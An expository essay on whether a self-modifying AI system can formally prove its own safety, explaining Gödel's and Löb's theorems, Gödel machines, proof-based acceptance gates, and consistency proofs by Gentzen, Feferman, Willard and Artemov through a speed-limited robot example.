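# Whether an AI system can prove its own safety, and whether such a proof is necessary or contingent

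## What it means for a system to prove itself safe

In self-validation, a system uses its own methods to establish that those methods, its behaviour or its values are correct. Logicians have studied a narrow form of this since 1931, when Kurt Gödel argued that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Self-validation matters for artificial intelligence because some programs can alter themselves, and a mathematical proof is about the strictest check anyone could apply to such a change.

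Suppose a program steers a delivery robot and may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the robot, running the changed code, will never move faster than two metres per second. An engineer notices that if the program's method of proof can "prove" something false, a proof doesn't guarantee that the robot will stay within the limit. She therefore asks the program to prove that whatever its method proves is true.

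Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a design much like this. A Gödel machine starts with ordinary problem-solving code and a proof searcher. The searcher generates candidate rewrites of the machine's code, each paired with an attempted proof, until it proves that making a rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone. The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too. The designers define utility with a formula for expected future reward, so the proof covers safety only if they include safety in that formula.

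Self-modifying agents face a looser check in the setup that *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes as common today. An agent proposes a code patch, a new prompt or a new version of its model, and an automated gate accepts or rejects it. The gate may be a test suite, an automated reviewer or a reward model (a model that scores outputs).

### Theories, proofs and checkers

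A formal theory T is a set of axioms and inference rules whose proofs a computer can check. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* requires one algorithm that decides whether a statement is an axiom and another that decides whether a step uses a rule correctly. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the natural numbers with addition and multiplication. PA also includes the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and the next number has it whenever a number does, then all natural numbers have it.

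PA has no separate symbols for 1 and 2. A stroke stands for "the next number after", so that 0′ is one and 0′′ is two. Here is a proof in PA that one and one make two:

1. 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, from the axiom x + y′ = (x + y)′.
2. 0′ + 0 = 0′, from the axiom x + 0 = x.
3. 0′ + 0′ = 0′′, from lines 1 and 2 by substitution.

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each line of such a list is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Since the list is finite, the checker always finishes. A program can also search for a proof of a sentence by checking all possible proofs in order. If the sentence has a proof, the program will eventually find it, but if it has none, the search may go on for ever.

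A proof checker certifies only that a conclusion follows from the axioms. Schmidhuber limits his machine to six instructions for modifying a proof, chosen so that it can add only lines that the axioms and rules allow. But the designer who wrote the axioms may have been mistaken about the hardware or the world.

### Turning statements about proofs into statements about numbers

PA's sentences are about numbers, so Gödel used a code to represent proofs as numbers. With this code, we can write the engineer's request about proofs as a sentence of PA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* has a version of the code small enough to work through by hand.

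Give each symbol a number: 1 for "0", 2 for the stroke and 5 for "=". The sentence "0 = 0" then becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. To pack the sequence into a single number, take the prime numbers in order and raise each to the corresponding power:

2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2 × 243 × 5 = 2430.

Every whole number above 1 factors into primes in exactly one way, so anyone can recover an expression from its number. The number 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2 and so the expression 0′. The false sentence "0 = 0′", which means that zero equals one, has the sequence 1, 5, 1, 2 and so the number 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ × 7² = 119,070.

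A proof is a sequence of sentences, and the same trick codes it as a single number. "x codes a proof of the sentence with code y" is then a relation between two numbers, like "x is divisible by y", and PA can express it, though the formula is far longer. Adding "there is an x such that" to the front gives the provability predicate, an arithmetical formula true of exactly those numbers that code provable sentences. Logicians write □P for "P has a proof in T". The consistency of T also becomes a sentence of arithmetic, Con(T). In the toy code above, Con(T) is the claim that no number codes a proof in T of sentence 119,070.

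Programs can be encoded as numbers in the same way. Moser and colleagues identify each agent with a number, since a model and the code that runs it together form a finite string of bits. The statement "This program never issues a speed command above the limit" can therefore be translated into arithmetic, and one can ask whether PA proves it.

### Consistency, soundness, completeness

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence, so a theory is consistent if and only if there is at least one sentence it does not prove. If the robot's theory were inconsistent, there would be a valid proof of safety for every possible change, including one that deleted the speed limit.

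An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter in a course on logic and computability, therefore concludes that even if a consistent theory T could prove Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, the proof would be no reason to think T consistent. An engineer who asks a system to prove itself safe may likewise get less reassurance from the proof than expected.

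Soundness is a stronger property than consistency. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness therefore depends on what the theory's sentences are about, here the natural numbers, whereas consistency depends only on what can be derived from its axioms. Every sound theory is consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true.

A consistent theory can still prove false statements about the natural numbers. For example, a theory whose only axiom is 0′ = 0 is consistent, because the axiom holds in a world with a single object that is its own successor. But the axiom is false of the natural numbers, where the successor of 0 is 1.

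*Computability theory*, a set of lecture notes, gives a less artificial example, which is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, the enlarged theory is consistent too, because otherwise PA could refute the new axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. But the enlarged theory is unsound, because the new axiom is false if PA is consistent.

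Suppose a program goes through PA's proofs one by one and switches the robot off if it finds a proof of "0 = 0′". The enlarged theory proves that the program will switch the robot off, but the program never will. Searching the theory for contradictions would not expose this mistake, because the theory is consistent. For each particular number, it correctly proves that the number does not code a proof of "0 = 0′", but it also proves that some number does.

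A theory is complete if, for every sentence in its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. Gödel's first theorem shows that PA is incomplete if it is consistent, and so is every consistent theory that extends it. Weaker or differently built theories can be complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the arithmetic of addition without multiplication, the elementary algebra of the real numbers and Euclidean geometry. But completeness alone doesn't make a theory good, since an inconsistent theory is trivially complete.

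Soundness and completeness mean something slightly different for a gate, an automatic procedure that always halts and accepts or rejects a proposed program or modification. A gate is sound if everything it approves has the property it checks for, so a gate that rejects every proposal is sound but useless. It is complete if it approves everything that has the property, so a gate that accepts every proposal is complete but dangerous. Moser and colleagues take the property to be genuine improvement on the current agent.

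*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two weaker conditions for an endless series of proposed changes. The risks of accepting a dangerous change must add up to a finite total over all steps, which leaves some chance that the gate never accepts one. The rates at which the gate accepts good changes must add up to infinity, so that the system keeps improving.

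Both vocabularies apply to a gate that accepts a change only if it finds a proof in T, within a set time, that the change is safe. If T is sound about the programs and machines in question, so is the gate. If T is incomplete, the gate will turn down some safe changes because T cannot prove them safe. Schmidhuber accepts this limitation in his machine, which must ignore any improvement that it cannot prove useful. Unsoundness is more dangerous, because it can lead the gate to approve changes that hurt people.

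Writers on the subject also ask whether a system is coherent, which can mean two things. Logical coherence is consistency, as above. Probabilistic coherence means that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Each degree lies between 0 and 1, a certainty gets 1, and the degrees for a claim and its negation add up to 1. A program that assigns 0.7 to "this change is safe" and 0.5 to "this change is not safe" is incoherent. The traditional argument against such beliefs uses a bet. Someone who held them would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the change is safe and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is not, and would lose 20 cents either way. A program can be coherent and still be badly wrong, for example if it assigns 0.99 to "this change is safe" and 0.01 to its negation when the change is catastrophic.

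### Four things a system might try to validate

"Prove that you are safe" can mean any of four things, and much confusion comes from answering one and claiming to have answered another.

The program might try to prove that its axioms are consistent. This statement is written Con(T), where T is the theory in which the program reasons, and it does not involve motors or speed limits.

The engineer also asked whether the program's conclusions are true, meaning that if T proves a change is safe, then the change is safe. For a single sentence P, this claim has the form □P → P, which logicians call a reflection principle. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that a consistent theory of PA's strength proves □P → P only when it also proves P, even though the principle seems like the least that a reasoner should grant about its own reasoning.

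A system can also prove claims about its own future behaviour, which is often easier. Suppose the last step of the robot's program replaces any speed command above two metres per second with a command for exactly two. A few lines of reasoning then show that the program never issues a higher command. Anyone who relies on this proof still has to trust T, the theory behind it, but T does not have to prove its own consistency or soundness. The proof shows that the program meets a specification, the formal statement of the property that the system is meant to have. Here the specification covers only the commands, not whether the wheels obey them.

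A proof can show that a program pursues the goal in its specification. Showing that the goal is good would require more axioms, about what is good, and those axioms would also need defending. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, for example, total reward goes up by 3 whenever two particular bits of the input read "11". From axioms like this, a machine might prove a great deal about how to bring "11" about, but it could not prove that "11" stands for anything worth having, because the axioms don't cover that. Similarly, the robot can keep to its speed limit while parked across a fire exit.

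### Necessary and contingent truths

Philosophers call a truth necessary if it could not have been false, and contingent if it could have been. That 2430 equals 2 × 3⁵ × 5 is necessary, because the multiplication would have the same answer however history had gone. Philosophers have long disputed why arithmetical truths are necessary. Peter Smith, in *An Introduction to Godel's Theorems*, sketches one proposal, the "logicist" view that they follow from logic and definitions alone. The distinction between necessary and contingent truths does not depend on whether that view is correct.

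Schmidhuber gives a sample axiom for a 64-bit machine, that the instruction pointer, which keeps the program's place, goes up by one at each step unless it has reached its maximum or a certain bit signals a jump. If this axiom is true of a particular computer, it is a contingent truth, because the manufacturer could have wired the computer differently. A damaged circuit could also make the axiom false of that computer tomorrow.

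Necessity is easy to confuse with certainty, but a fact can have either one without the other. A far-off digit of π is necessarily what it is, even if nobody ever computes it. The owner of a computer may have no doubt that it is switched on, although that fact is contingent.

A safety proof for the robot draws on both necessary and contingent truths. It shows that if the hardware obeys the axioms and runs this code, then no command exceeds the limit. That implication is mathematical and therefore necessary, but whether the robot's hardware meets the conditions is a contingent fact. When a system offers a proof of its own safety, its users need to ask what a system can establish about itself and what kind of truth a safety guarantee is.

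## What a formal theory cannot prove about itself

The engineer asked the robot's program to prove that its method of proof proves only true statements. The program cannot do this if it reasons in PA, or in any consistent theory that extends PA and has axioms a computer can recognise. This follows from two theorems of Gödel's and one of Martin Löb's.

### Gödel's two theorems

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as J. Barkley Rosser improved it in 1936, applies to any consistent theory that has computable axioms and contains a little arithmetic. Seven axioms about 0, successors, addition and multiplication are enough, without induction. Every such theory is incomplete, meaning that it can neither prove nor disprove some sentence in its language.

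The proof uses a result called the diagonal lemma. Take any property of numbers that T's language can express. The lemma supplies a sentence that T proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence's own code number has that property. Gödel applied this to the property of not coding a provable sentence, and so obtained a sentence G for which T proves

G ↔ ¬□G.

Suppose T proved G. A computer could check the proof, and T contains enough arithmetic to reproduce the check, so T would prove □G. But T would also prove ¬□G, which follows from G, so T would be inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove G, and since G is equivalent to the claim that T does not prove G, G is true.

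The theorem is about proof in one particular theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, so it does not show that there are truths nobody can prove. Anyone can add G to T as an axiom, and G then has a one-line proof, although the enlarged theory will have an undecided sentence of its own.

The second incompleteness theorem concerns a sentence that people had wanted to prove. In full, it runs as follows. If

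- a computer can recognise T's axioms,
- T contains enough arithmetic,
- T is consistent, and
- the formula □ expresses provability in T in a standard way,

then T does not prove Con(T).

Without the condition on axioms, a theory could have every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom, but then no program could check its proofs. "Enough arithmetic" means rather more here than in the first theorem. The usual proofs need about as much as primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a theory weaker than PA that allows induction only for formulas without "for all" or "there is". Consistency is needed because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including Con(T).

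The condition on □ is the easiest to overlook. Rosser's modified predicate is true of a sentence if the sentence has a proof and its negation has no proof with a smaller code number. If T is consistent, this predicate is true of exactly the sentences that T proves. Yet T can prove that no contradiction is provable in Rosser's sense. So the theorem depends on how a sentence expresses consistency, and some theories prove their own consistency because this condition or another one is not met.

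Gödel only sketched the proof of the second theorem and never published the sequel in which he meant to give the details. John von Neumann had heard him announce the first theorem in September 1930 and independently worked out the second by November. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first detailed proof in 1939.

### The derivability conditions

Logicians now usually spell out "a standard way" with three derivability conditions, which must hold for all sentences P and Q:

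- **D1.** If T proves P, then T proves □P.
- **D2.** T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- **D3.** T proves □P → □□P.

Kurahashi (2019), in *A note on derivability conditions*, credits the first two to Hilbert and Bernays and D3 to Löb.

PA's ordinary provability predicate meets all three. For D1, suppose PA proves P. Some number codes the proof, and PA can prove this by calculation, so PA proves that such a number exists. For D2, joining a proof of P → Q to a proof of P and adding Q as a last line gives a proof of Q. This operation on code numbers is definable in PA, and PA proves that it always works. D3 requires carrying out the argument for D1 inside PA, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* says takes about a dozen pages of tedious tinkering. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) describes a computer-checked proof of both theorems in the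 proof assistant Isabelle. That proof uses the derivability conditions to avoid formalising the whole of the first theorem a second time inside the theory.

The conditions are enough for the theorem, but they do not define provability. The formula "x codes a sentence" also satisfies them, because T proves it of every sentence. For this formula, the second theorem shows only that a consistent T cannot prove that "0 = 0′" is not a sentence. *On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* (2026) uses a more interesting substitute for provability. There, □P means that P is true in every model of a certain kind (a model is a structure that satisfies the axioms), and the same conditions yield incompleteness theorems about models.

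There is also more than one way to write "T is consistent". One sentence states that T does not prove a particular contradiction, another that T never proves both a formula and its negation, and a third that some formula has no proof in T. These are equivalent for PA's ordinary provability predicate, but can fail to be equivalent for less natural ones. Kurahashi shows that D1–D3 rule out a proof in T of the first sentence but not always of the third, which is the one Gödel used. Con(T) below is the first sentence.

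### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that T proves H ↔ □H. Does T prove H itself? Nothing in the form of H seems to settle the matter. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that T does prove H, because of a more general fact:

**If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.**

The suggestion to state the result so generally came from the journal's anonymous referee, who was Henkin.

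Löb's paper ends with a paradox in ordinary language that parallels his proof. One version is the sentence "If this sentence is true, then the robot is safe." Suppose the sentence is true. Then the conditional holds and its first half is satisfied, so the robot is safe. This shows that if the sentence is true, the robot is safe. But that is the sentence itself, so it is true, and the robot is safe. The same reasoning would "prove" any claim put in place of "the robot is safe."

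Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable in T". Suppose that T proves □P → P. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → P, and T then proves each of these lines:

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → P), by the diagonal lemma.
2. ψ → (□ψ → P), from line 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → P)), from line 2 by D1.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → P), from line 3 by D2.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □P), from line 4 by D2.
6. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
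7. □ψ → □P, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □P → P, by assumption.
9. □ψ → P, from lines 7 and 8.
10. ψ, from lines 1 and 9.
11. □ψ, from line 10 by D1.
12. P, from lines 9 and 11.

Up to line 7, the argument shows only that if ψ has a proof, so does P. Line 8 then goes from "P has a proof" to P. The corresponding step in the paradox, from "P is true" to P, is obvious and needs no extra premise. The step from "P has a proof" to P has to be proved separately, which is why Löb's reasoning does not prove everything.

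The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Let ⊥ be the contradiction 0 = 0′, so that Con(T) is the sentence ¬□⊥. Since T refutes ⊥, Con(T) is equivalent in T to □⊥ → ⊥, the reflection principle for ⊥. If T proved Con(T), it would therefore prove □⊥ → ⊥ and, by Löb's theorem, ⊥ itself. So a consistent T does not prove Con(T).

Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from the second incompleteness theorem, as Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) note in *Feferman's completeness theorem*. Suppose PA proves □P → P, and add ¬P to PA as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□P, the statement that PA does not prove P. It follows that adding ¬P to PA causes no contradiction, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, it must then be inconsistent, so PA proves P.

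Löb's theorem adds a good deal to Gödel's, because it covers the reflection principle "if PA proves P, then P" for every sentence P, while consistency is that principle for a single false sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* observes that all of PA's theorems are true of the natural numbers. Yet PA proves the reflection principle for P only when it already proves P, and in those cases the principle is trivial because a proved sentence follows from any assumption.

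Suppose the robot's program is considering a change to its code and has not yet looked for a proof that the change is safe. The engineer wants assurance in advance that if the program finds such a proof, the change really will be safe. The program can prove this only if T already proves the change is safe. Agents that must approve their successors by proof face the same difficulty.

A consistent T also cannot prove that any particular sentence is unprovable in T. T can prove that if even one sentence lacks a proof in T, then T is consistent, so proving a sentence unprovable would let T prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves that deleting the speed limit is unsafe. T still cannot prove that there is no proof in T that the deletion is safe. It can prove only that if T is consistent, no such proof exists. Similarly, PA proves the second incompleteness theorem about itself, which states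 that if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove Con(PA).

### Truth, and a theory that proves itself inconsistent

The engineer's request was really about soundness, which T cannot even state in a single sentence. To state that everything T proves is true, one needs a formula Tr(x) for "x codes a true sentence". At a minimum, T should prove

Tr(the code of A) ↔ A

for every sentence A in its language. Alfred Tarski's theorem is that a consistent T with enough arithmetic has no such formula.

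Löb's theorem also implies that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. A formula that satisfied all of Tarski's equivalences would also satisfy D1–D3, and T would prove "if A is true, then A" for every A. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove every A and so be inconsistent. Gödel noticed in 1930, while trying to prove the consistency of a stronger theory, that arithmetic cannot define its own truth, and this led him toward incompleteness. Instead of a single sentence about truth, logicians use a separate reflection principle for each sentence.

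To trust a proof in T that the robot's program never issues a command above the speed limit of two metres per second, the engineer needs to know only that T is consistent, which is a weaker condition than full soundness. If the claim is false, the program issues a higher command at some particular step, and calculating what it does up to that step gives a proof in T that the claim is false. If T also proved the claim, T would be inconsistent. A consistent theory of this strength therefore never proves a false claim that a program will never do something, provided each step can be checked by calculation.

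Proving a formal theory T consistent within T itself would not help someone who doubts T, since doubts about a system, as Chow (2018) remarks in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, "would hardly be allayed just because it vouched for itself". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem matters more because it ruled out Hilbert's plan to justify strong theories such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, by proving them consistent in a much weaker theory that reasons only about finite strings of symbols. ZFC proves everything that the weaker theory proves, so if ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, neither can the weaker theory.

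A theory's proof of its own inconsistency can be just as worthless, because a consistent theory can prove itself inconsistent. If T is a consistent theory to which the second theorem applies, then the theory U, formed by adding the axiom ¬Con(T) to T, is consistent for the same reason as PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". U proves that T contains a proof of a contradiction. U also proves that any proof in T is a proof in U, since U has all of T's axioms. Hence U proves that U is inconsistent.

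So U proves □⊥ (with □ now standing for provability in U), and like any theory of arithmetic it proves ¬⊥. Together these refute □⊥ → ⊥, so U is a consistent theory that disproves one of its own reflection principles. U can prove the false statement □⊥ and remain consistent because its axioms hold in "non-standard" structures, which have extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. Still, since U is consistent, if it proves that the robot's program never does something, the program never does it.

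### Gentzen's proof from outside

The second theorem does not rule out a proof of Con(PA) in some other theory. The usual proof takes a few lines of set theory. The natural numbers satisfy all the axioms of PA, the rules of inference preserve truth, and a statement and its negation cannot both be true, so PA proves no contradiction. This argument needs far less than the full strength of ZFC. Chow notes that, by the ordinary standards of mathematics, it settles whether PA is consistent.

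Someone who doubts PA may find the proof less persuasive, because it assumes that every formula of PA states a definite fact about the numbers, however deeply the formula nests "for all" and "there is". Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields Medalist, questioned this assumption in a 2010 lecture. No general method decides in a finite time whether such a formula holds, and he was not convinced that arithmetic is consistent.

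Gerhard Gentzen published a different kind of proof in 1936. It uses ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers, but only those below an ordinal called ε₀. Chow shows how to write these as finite nested lists, so nobody has to picture an infinite object. The empty list `[]` is 0, `[[]]` is 1, `[[],[]]` is 2, and so on. The list `[[[]]]` comes after all of these and stands for the first infinite ordinal, ω. Further nesting gives ω·2, ω² and much larger ordinals, and a simple rule determines which of any two lists is larger.

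Gentzen's argument has these steps:

1. Assign to every proof in PA an ordinal below ε₀.
2. Describe a procedure that turns any proof of a contradiction into another proof of a contradiction with a smaller ordinal.
3. Suppose that PA proves a contradiction. Repeating the procedure would then produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀.
4. No such sequence exists, so PA proves no contradiction.

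Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) can carry out every step of Gentzen's consistency proof for Peano arithmetic except the claim that there is no infinite descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀. That claim is a form of transfinite induction up to ε₀. Pohlers's lecture notes also describe the proof as finitistic apart from this induction.

A descent through the ordinals that starts at ω must end because the next ordinal down is a finite number, and however large it is, at most that many steps remain. From ω·2 we can descend for a while through ordinals of the form ω plus a finite number, but we must then drop to ω or below, where the same reasoning applies. For ordinals closer to ε₀ the reasoning is more intricate but of the same general kind. PA can prove the principle for each particular ordinal below ε₀, but not for all of them at once, since otherwise it could carry out Gentzen's proof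 and establish Con(PA).

Mathematicians disagree about how much the proof adds to anyone's confidence. *From Boolean Valued Analysis to Quantum Set Theory* (2021) quotes Bourbaki, a collective of French mathematicians, as saying that the certainty of such reasoning is "essentially a matter of personal psychology for each mathematician". This seems too dismissive. Gentzen replaced general trust in PA, which allows induction on formulas of any complexity, with trust in PRA and one further principle that a sceptic can examine separately. A reader may examine that principle and remain unconvinced, as Voevodsky did. Bourbaki also said that similar proofs for stronger theories would be important progress, and logicians have since found them for the theory of real numbers and for a substantial part of set theory.

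### Adding consistency as an axiom, again and again

Someone who trusts T could add Con(T) to its axioms. The resulting theory, T₁, proves that T is consistent but not that T₁ is, so the next theory, T₂, adds Con(T₁), and so on. By the second theorem, each theory is strictly stronger than the one before, as *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) explains. The sequence continues past the finite stages. The theory T_ω combines all of them, and a computer can still list its axioms. T_ω still does not prove Con(T_ω), so one can add that and continue through the ordinals.

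The starting theory has to be more than consistent. Let U be the theory above that proves its own inconsistency. Con(U) is true, but adding it to U produces a contradiction, because U already proves its negation. This cannot happen if T is sound, because each new axiom is true and so every theory in the sequence is sound.

Alan Turing studied sequences of this kind in the 1930s, including a version that adds reflection principles. He showed that for every true claim that something never happens, a suitable sequence starting from PA proves the claim by stage ω + 1. In 1962 Solomon Feferman used a stronger reflection principle, which covers formulas with variables, to show that every true sentence of arithmetic is provable in some sequence of this kind. Pakhomov and colleagues found that even the sequences for complicated sentences need not be very long. For example, a true claim of the form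 "for all x there is a y such that for all z …" needs no more than ω + 1 steps.

Repeated self-trust appears to overcome incompleteness only because of how the theories are described. In a simplified version of Turing's method, suppose the robot's program never issues a command above the limit, although nobody has proved this. A second program lists the axioms of PA while checking the robot's commands at each step, starting from step 0. If it ever finds a command above the limit, it adds an axiom stating that the theory it lists is consistent.

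In fact the program never finds such a command, so what it lists is exactly PA. With the added axiom that the listed theory is consistent, PA can prove that the robot keeps to its limit. If the robot exceeded its limit, the listed theory would include its own consistency as an axiom. By the second incompleteness theorem, the listed theory would then be inconsistent, contradicting the new axiom.

The engineer learns nothing from this proof. The new axiom looks like the modest claim that PA is consistent, but she must already know that the robot never breaks the limit to tell that the list contains only PA's axioms. Turing's and Feferman's proofs both rely on such descriptions of axioms, as Pakhomov and colleagues explain, and Feferman's combines the descriptions in far more complicated ways. According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), Feferman emphasised that the results have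 limited significance for what anyone can come to know.

### Does certification lead to an endless regress?

Writers on AI often draw a general conclusion from these theorems. In a typical version, *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* argues that a theorem prover working in T cannot certify its own correctness, so certification requires a stronger system, which cannot certify itself either, leading to an infinite regress.

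Within the scope of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory proves its own consistency, and adding consistency statements as axioms never produces one that does. Any theory that proves such a theory T consistent must therefore prove something that T does not. If an engineer refuses to rely on a theory until another theory she already relies on has proved it consistent, she will never rely on any.

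But the certifying theory need not be stronger than T in the sense of proving everything T proves and more. Gentzen's proof works in PRA with one added principle. As Chow points out, this theory is neither weaker nor stronger than PA. It proves Con(PA), which PA cannot do, but it lacks PA's induction for complicated formulas. A person could consistently doubt that part of PA and still accept Gentzen's principle.

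The regress also has little to do with Gödel's theorem. Every proof starts from assumptions, and a sceptic can always ask for a proof of those. Chow observes that this is obvious without the theorem. In arithmetic, as in everything else, people eventually have to accept something without a proof from something more basic.

People may have good grounds for accepting that a theory T is consistent even if T cannot prove it. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what one can derive from T's axioms, but it leaves open whether a conclusive argument outside T could show that T is consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such an argument is perfectly possible for many theories. For Peano arithmetic (PA), one can look at the axioms and see that they are true of the natural numbers. Someone uneasy about that can study Gentzen's argument, which shows that PA is consistent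 from different assumptions. Many mathematicians have also used this kind of reasoning without meeting a contradiction, but that is weaker evidence, since the shortest proof of a contradiction might be longer than anything a person would ever write.

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel made the related point that anyone who sees that certain axioms are correct also sees, with the same certainty, that they are consistent, which the axioms themselves do not prove. If the engineer accepts the program's proofs because she thinks T is sound, she already has a reason to believe Con(T), and it is just as strong as her reason for relying on T. A proof of Con(T) in a larger theory would help her only if she had better, or at least different, reasons to trust that theory.

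Such grounds are fallible, and a few mathematicians have rejected them. About a year after Voevodsky's lecture, Edward Nelson of Princeton announced a proof that even a small fragment of PRA is inconsistent. Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error in the proof. Nelson withdrew the claim but still held that the consistency of PA was an open problem.

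## Theories that do prove their own consistency, in some sense

A theory that fails one of the conditions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem may prove a statement of its own consistency, and logicians have built several that do. What an engineer can learn from such a proof depends on which condition the theory fails.

### Redefining "proof" and "axiom"

*Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) gives a deliberately crude example. Call a sentence "provable\*" if it has a proof in T and is not 0 = 0′. T then trivially proves that 0 = 0′ is not provable\*, whether or not T is consistent. The new predicate breaks the derivability condition D2, because proofs of P and P → 0 = 0′ combine into a proof of 0 = 0′, which the definition excludes.

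Rosser's predicate also violates the hypothesis that □ expresses provability in a standard way, but less blatantly. It ignores a proof of a sentence if the sentence's negation has a proof with a smaller code number. T has a short proof that 0 ≠ 0′, with some code k, so a proof of 0 = 0′ counts only if its code is smaller than k. If no number below k codes a proof of 0 = 0′, T can prove this case by case, and so prove its own "Rosser consistency".

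The check doesn't cover any proof beyond k, so even a very weak arithmetic proves the Rosser consistency of many inconsistent theories, namely those in which a proof of 0 ≠ 0′ comes before the first proof of 0 = 0′. Richard Kimberly Heck, a philosopher at Brown University, made this point in a post that Artemov (2019) reproduces in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*. The philosopher Michael Detlefsen asked whether the derivability conditions are essential to the idea of provability or only one convenient way to formalise it. Either way, a consistency check that an inconsistent theory can pass is of no use to an engineer.

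In 1960, Solomon Feferman kept the ordinary notion of proof but changed how the axioms are described. His construction relies on Andrzej Mostowski's 1952 theorem that PA proves the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. With PA's axioms in a fixed order, an axiom can be called "harmless" if no contradiction follows from it together with the axioms before it. If PA is consistent, all its axioms are harmless, so "the harmless axioms of PA" and "the axioms of PA" describe the same set.

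Under that description, PA proves itself consistent. Any proof uses finitely many axioms. If the last of them in the order is harmless, no contradiction follows from it and its predecessors, so the proof doesn't end in one. By Mostowski's theorem, PA can also prove each particular axiom harmless. But it cannot prove that all of them are, because that would amount to proving Con(PA). So PA proves that the theory of harmless axioms is consistent but cannot prove that this theory is PA. Feferman gave up the hypothesis that a computer can recognise an axiom from its description. To confirm that an axiom is harmless, a program would have to search for a contradiction forever.

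### Weaker arithmetic and a different logic

From the 1990s on, the computer scientist Dan Willard studied theories that lack some of the arithmetic that Gödel's theorem requires. They take subtraction and division as basic operations and use division to express "x times y is z". Such a theory can prove that three times four is twelve, but not that every two numbers have a product.

Roughly, the missing fact matters because joining two proofs gives a proof whose code is at least about as large as the product of their codes. D2 requires the theory to prove that the joined proof exists, which it cannot do if it cannot prove that the product exists. The versions that prove that every two numbers have a sum also need a restricted proof format that lacks the usual rule for deriving Q from P and P → Q.

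Willard's theories prove their own consistency in one line, because it is an axiom: no contradiction follows from these axioms, including this one. Adding such an axiom to PA would produce a contradiction. Willard used ordinary mathematics, from outside his theories, to show that it doesn't produce one in them. The evidence for their consistency is therefore his argument rather than the axiom. The theories can still include suitably rewritten versions of all PA's theorems of the form "this never happens", so a proof that the robot's program never issues a command above the speed limit could carry over from PA.

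Bryan Ford's grounded arithmetic, from November 2026, uses a "paracomplete" logic, which gives up the classical principle that every sentence is either true or false. According to Artemov's *Provability of Consistency* (2026), Ford derives a single sentence asserting consistency by adding a new rule of inference, which makes the theory strictly stronger. If so, the consistency proof relies on more than the base theory.

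### Consistency as a list of statements

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, argues that PA proves its own consistency with its ordinary axioms, logic and notion of proof. He drops the assumption that a single sentence has to express consistency. *The Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2019) started a debate about this claim that has continued since.

Write n : P for "n codes a proof in PA of P", and ⊥ for 0 = 0′. Con(PA) is then the sentence ∀x ¬(x : ⊥), where ∀x means "for all x". Artemov replaces it with an endless list, the consistency schema:

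¬(0 : ⊥), ¬(1 : ⊥), ¬(2 : ⊥), …

Con(PA) is true of the natural numbers exactly when everything on the list is. But if PA is consistent, it already proves each item on the list by calculation, so adding the whole list as axioms gives no new theorems, while adding Con(PA) gives a stronger theory.

Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, concludes that Con(PA) is not equivalent in PA to the consistency of PA. He explains the gap with the non-standard structures that satisfy PA's axioms. Con(PA) is false in some of them, but only because an extra element meets the formal definition of a proof of ⊥ without coding a proof that anyone could write down. Artemov argues that consistency is about proofs people could write down, so Con(PA) is too strong to express it.

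It remains to say what a proof of an infinite list would be. Proving the items one at a time would never end, so Artemov asks for a selector proof, which has two finite parts:

- a selector, which is a computable function s that, given any n, produces a proof in PA of item n;
- a verifier, which is one ordinary proof in PA that s always succeeds. In symbols, it proves ∀x [s(x) : F(x)], where F(x) is item x on the list.

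Mathematicians reason in this way without giving it a name. PA has no single sentence for the law that every formula P is equivalent to ¬¬P. To prove the law, a logician describes a recipe that turns any formula P into a proof of P ↔ ¬¬P, and observes that the recipe always works.

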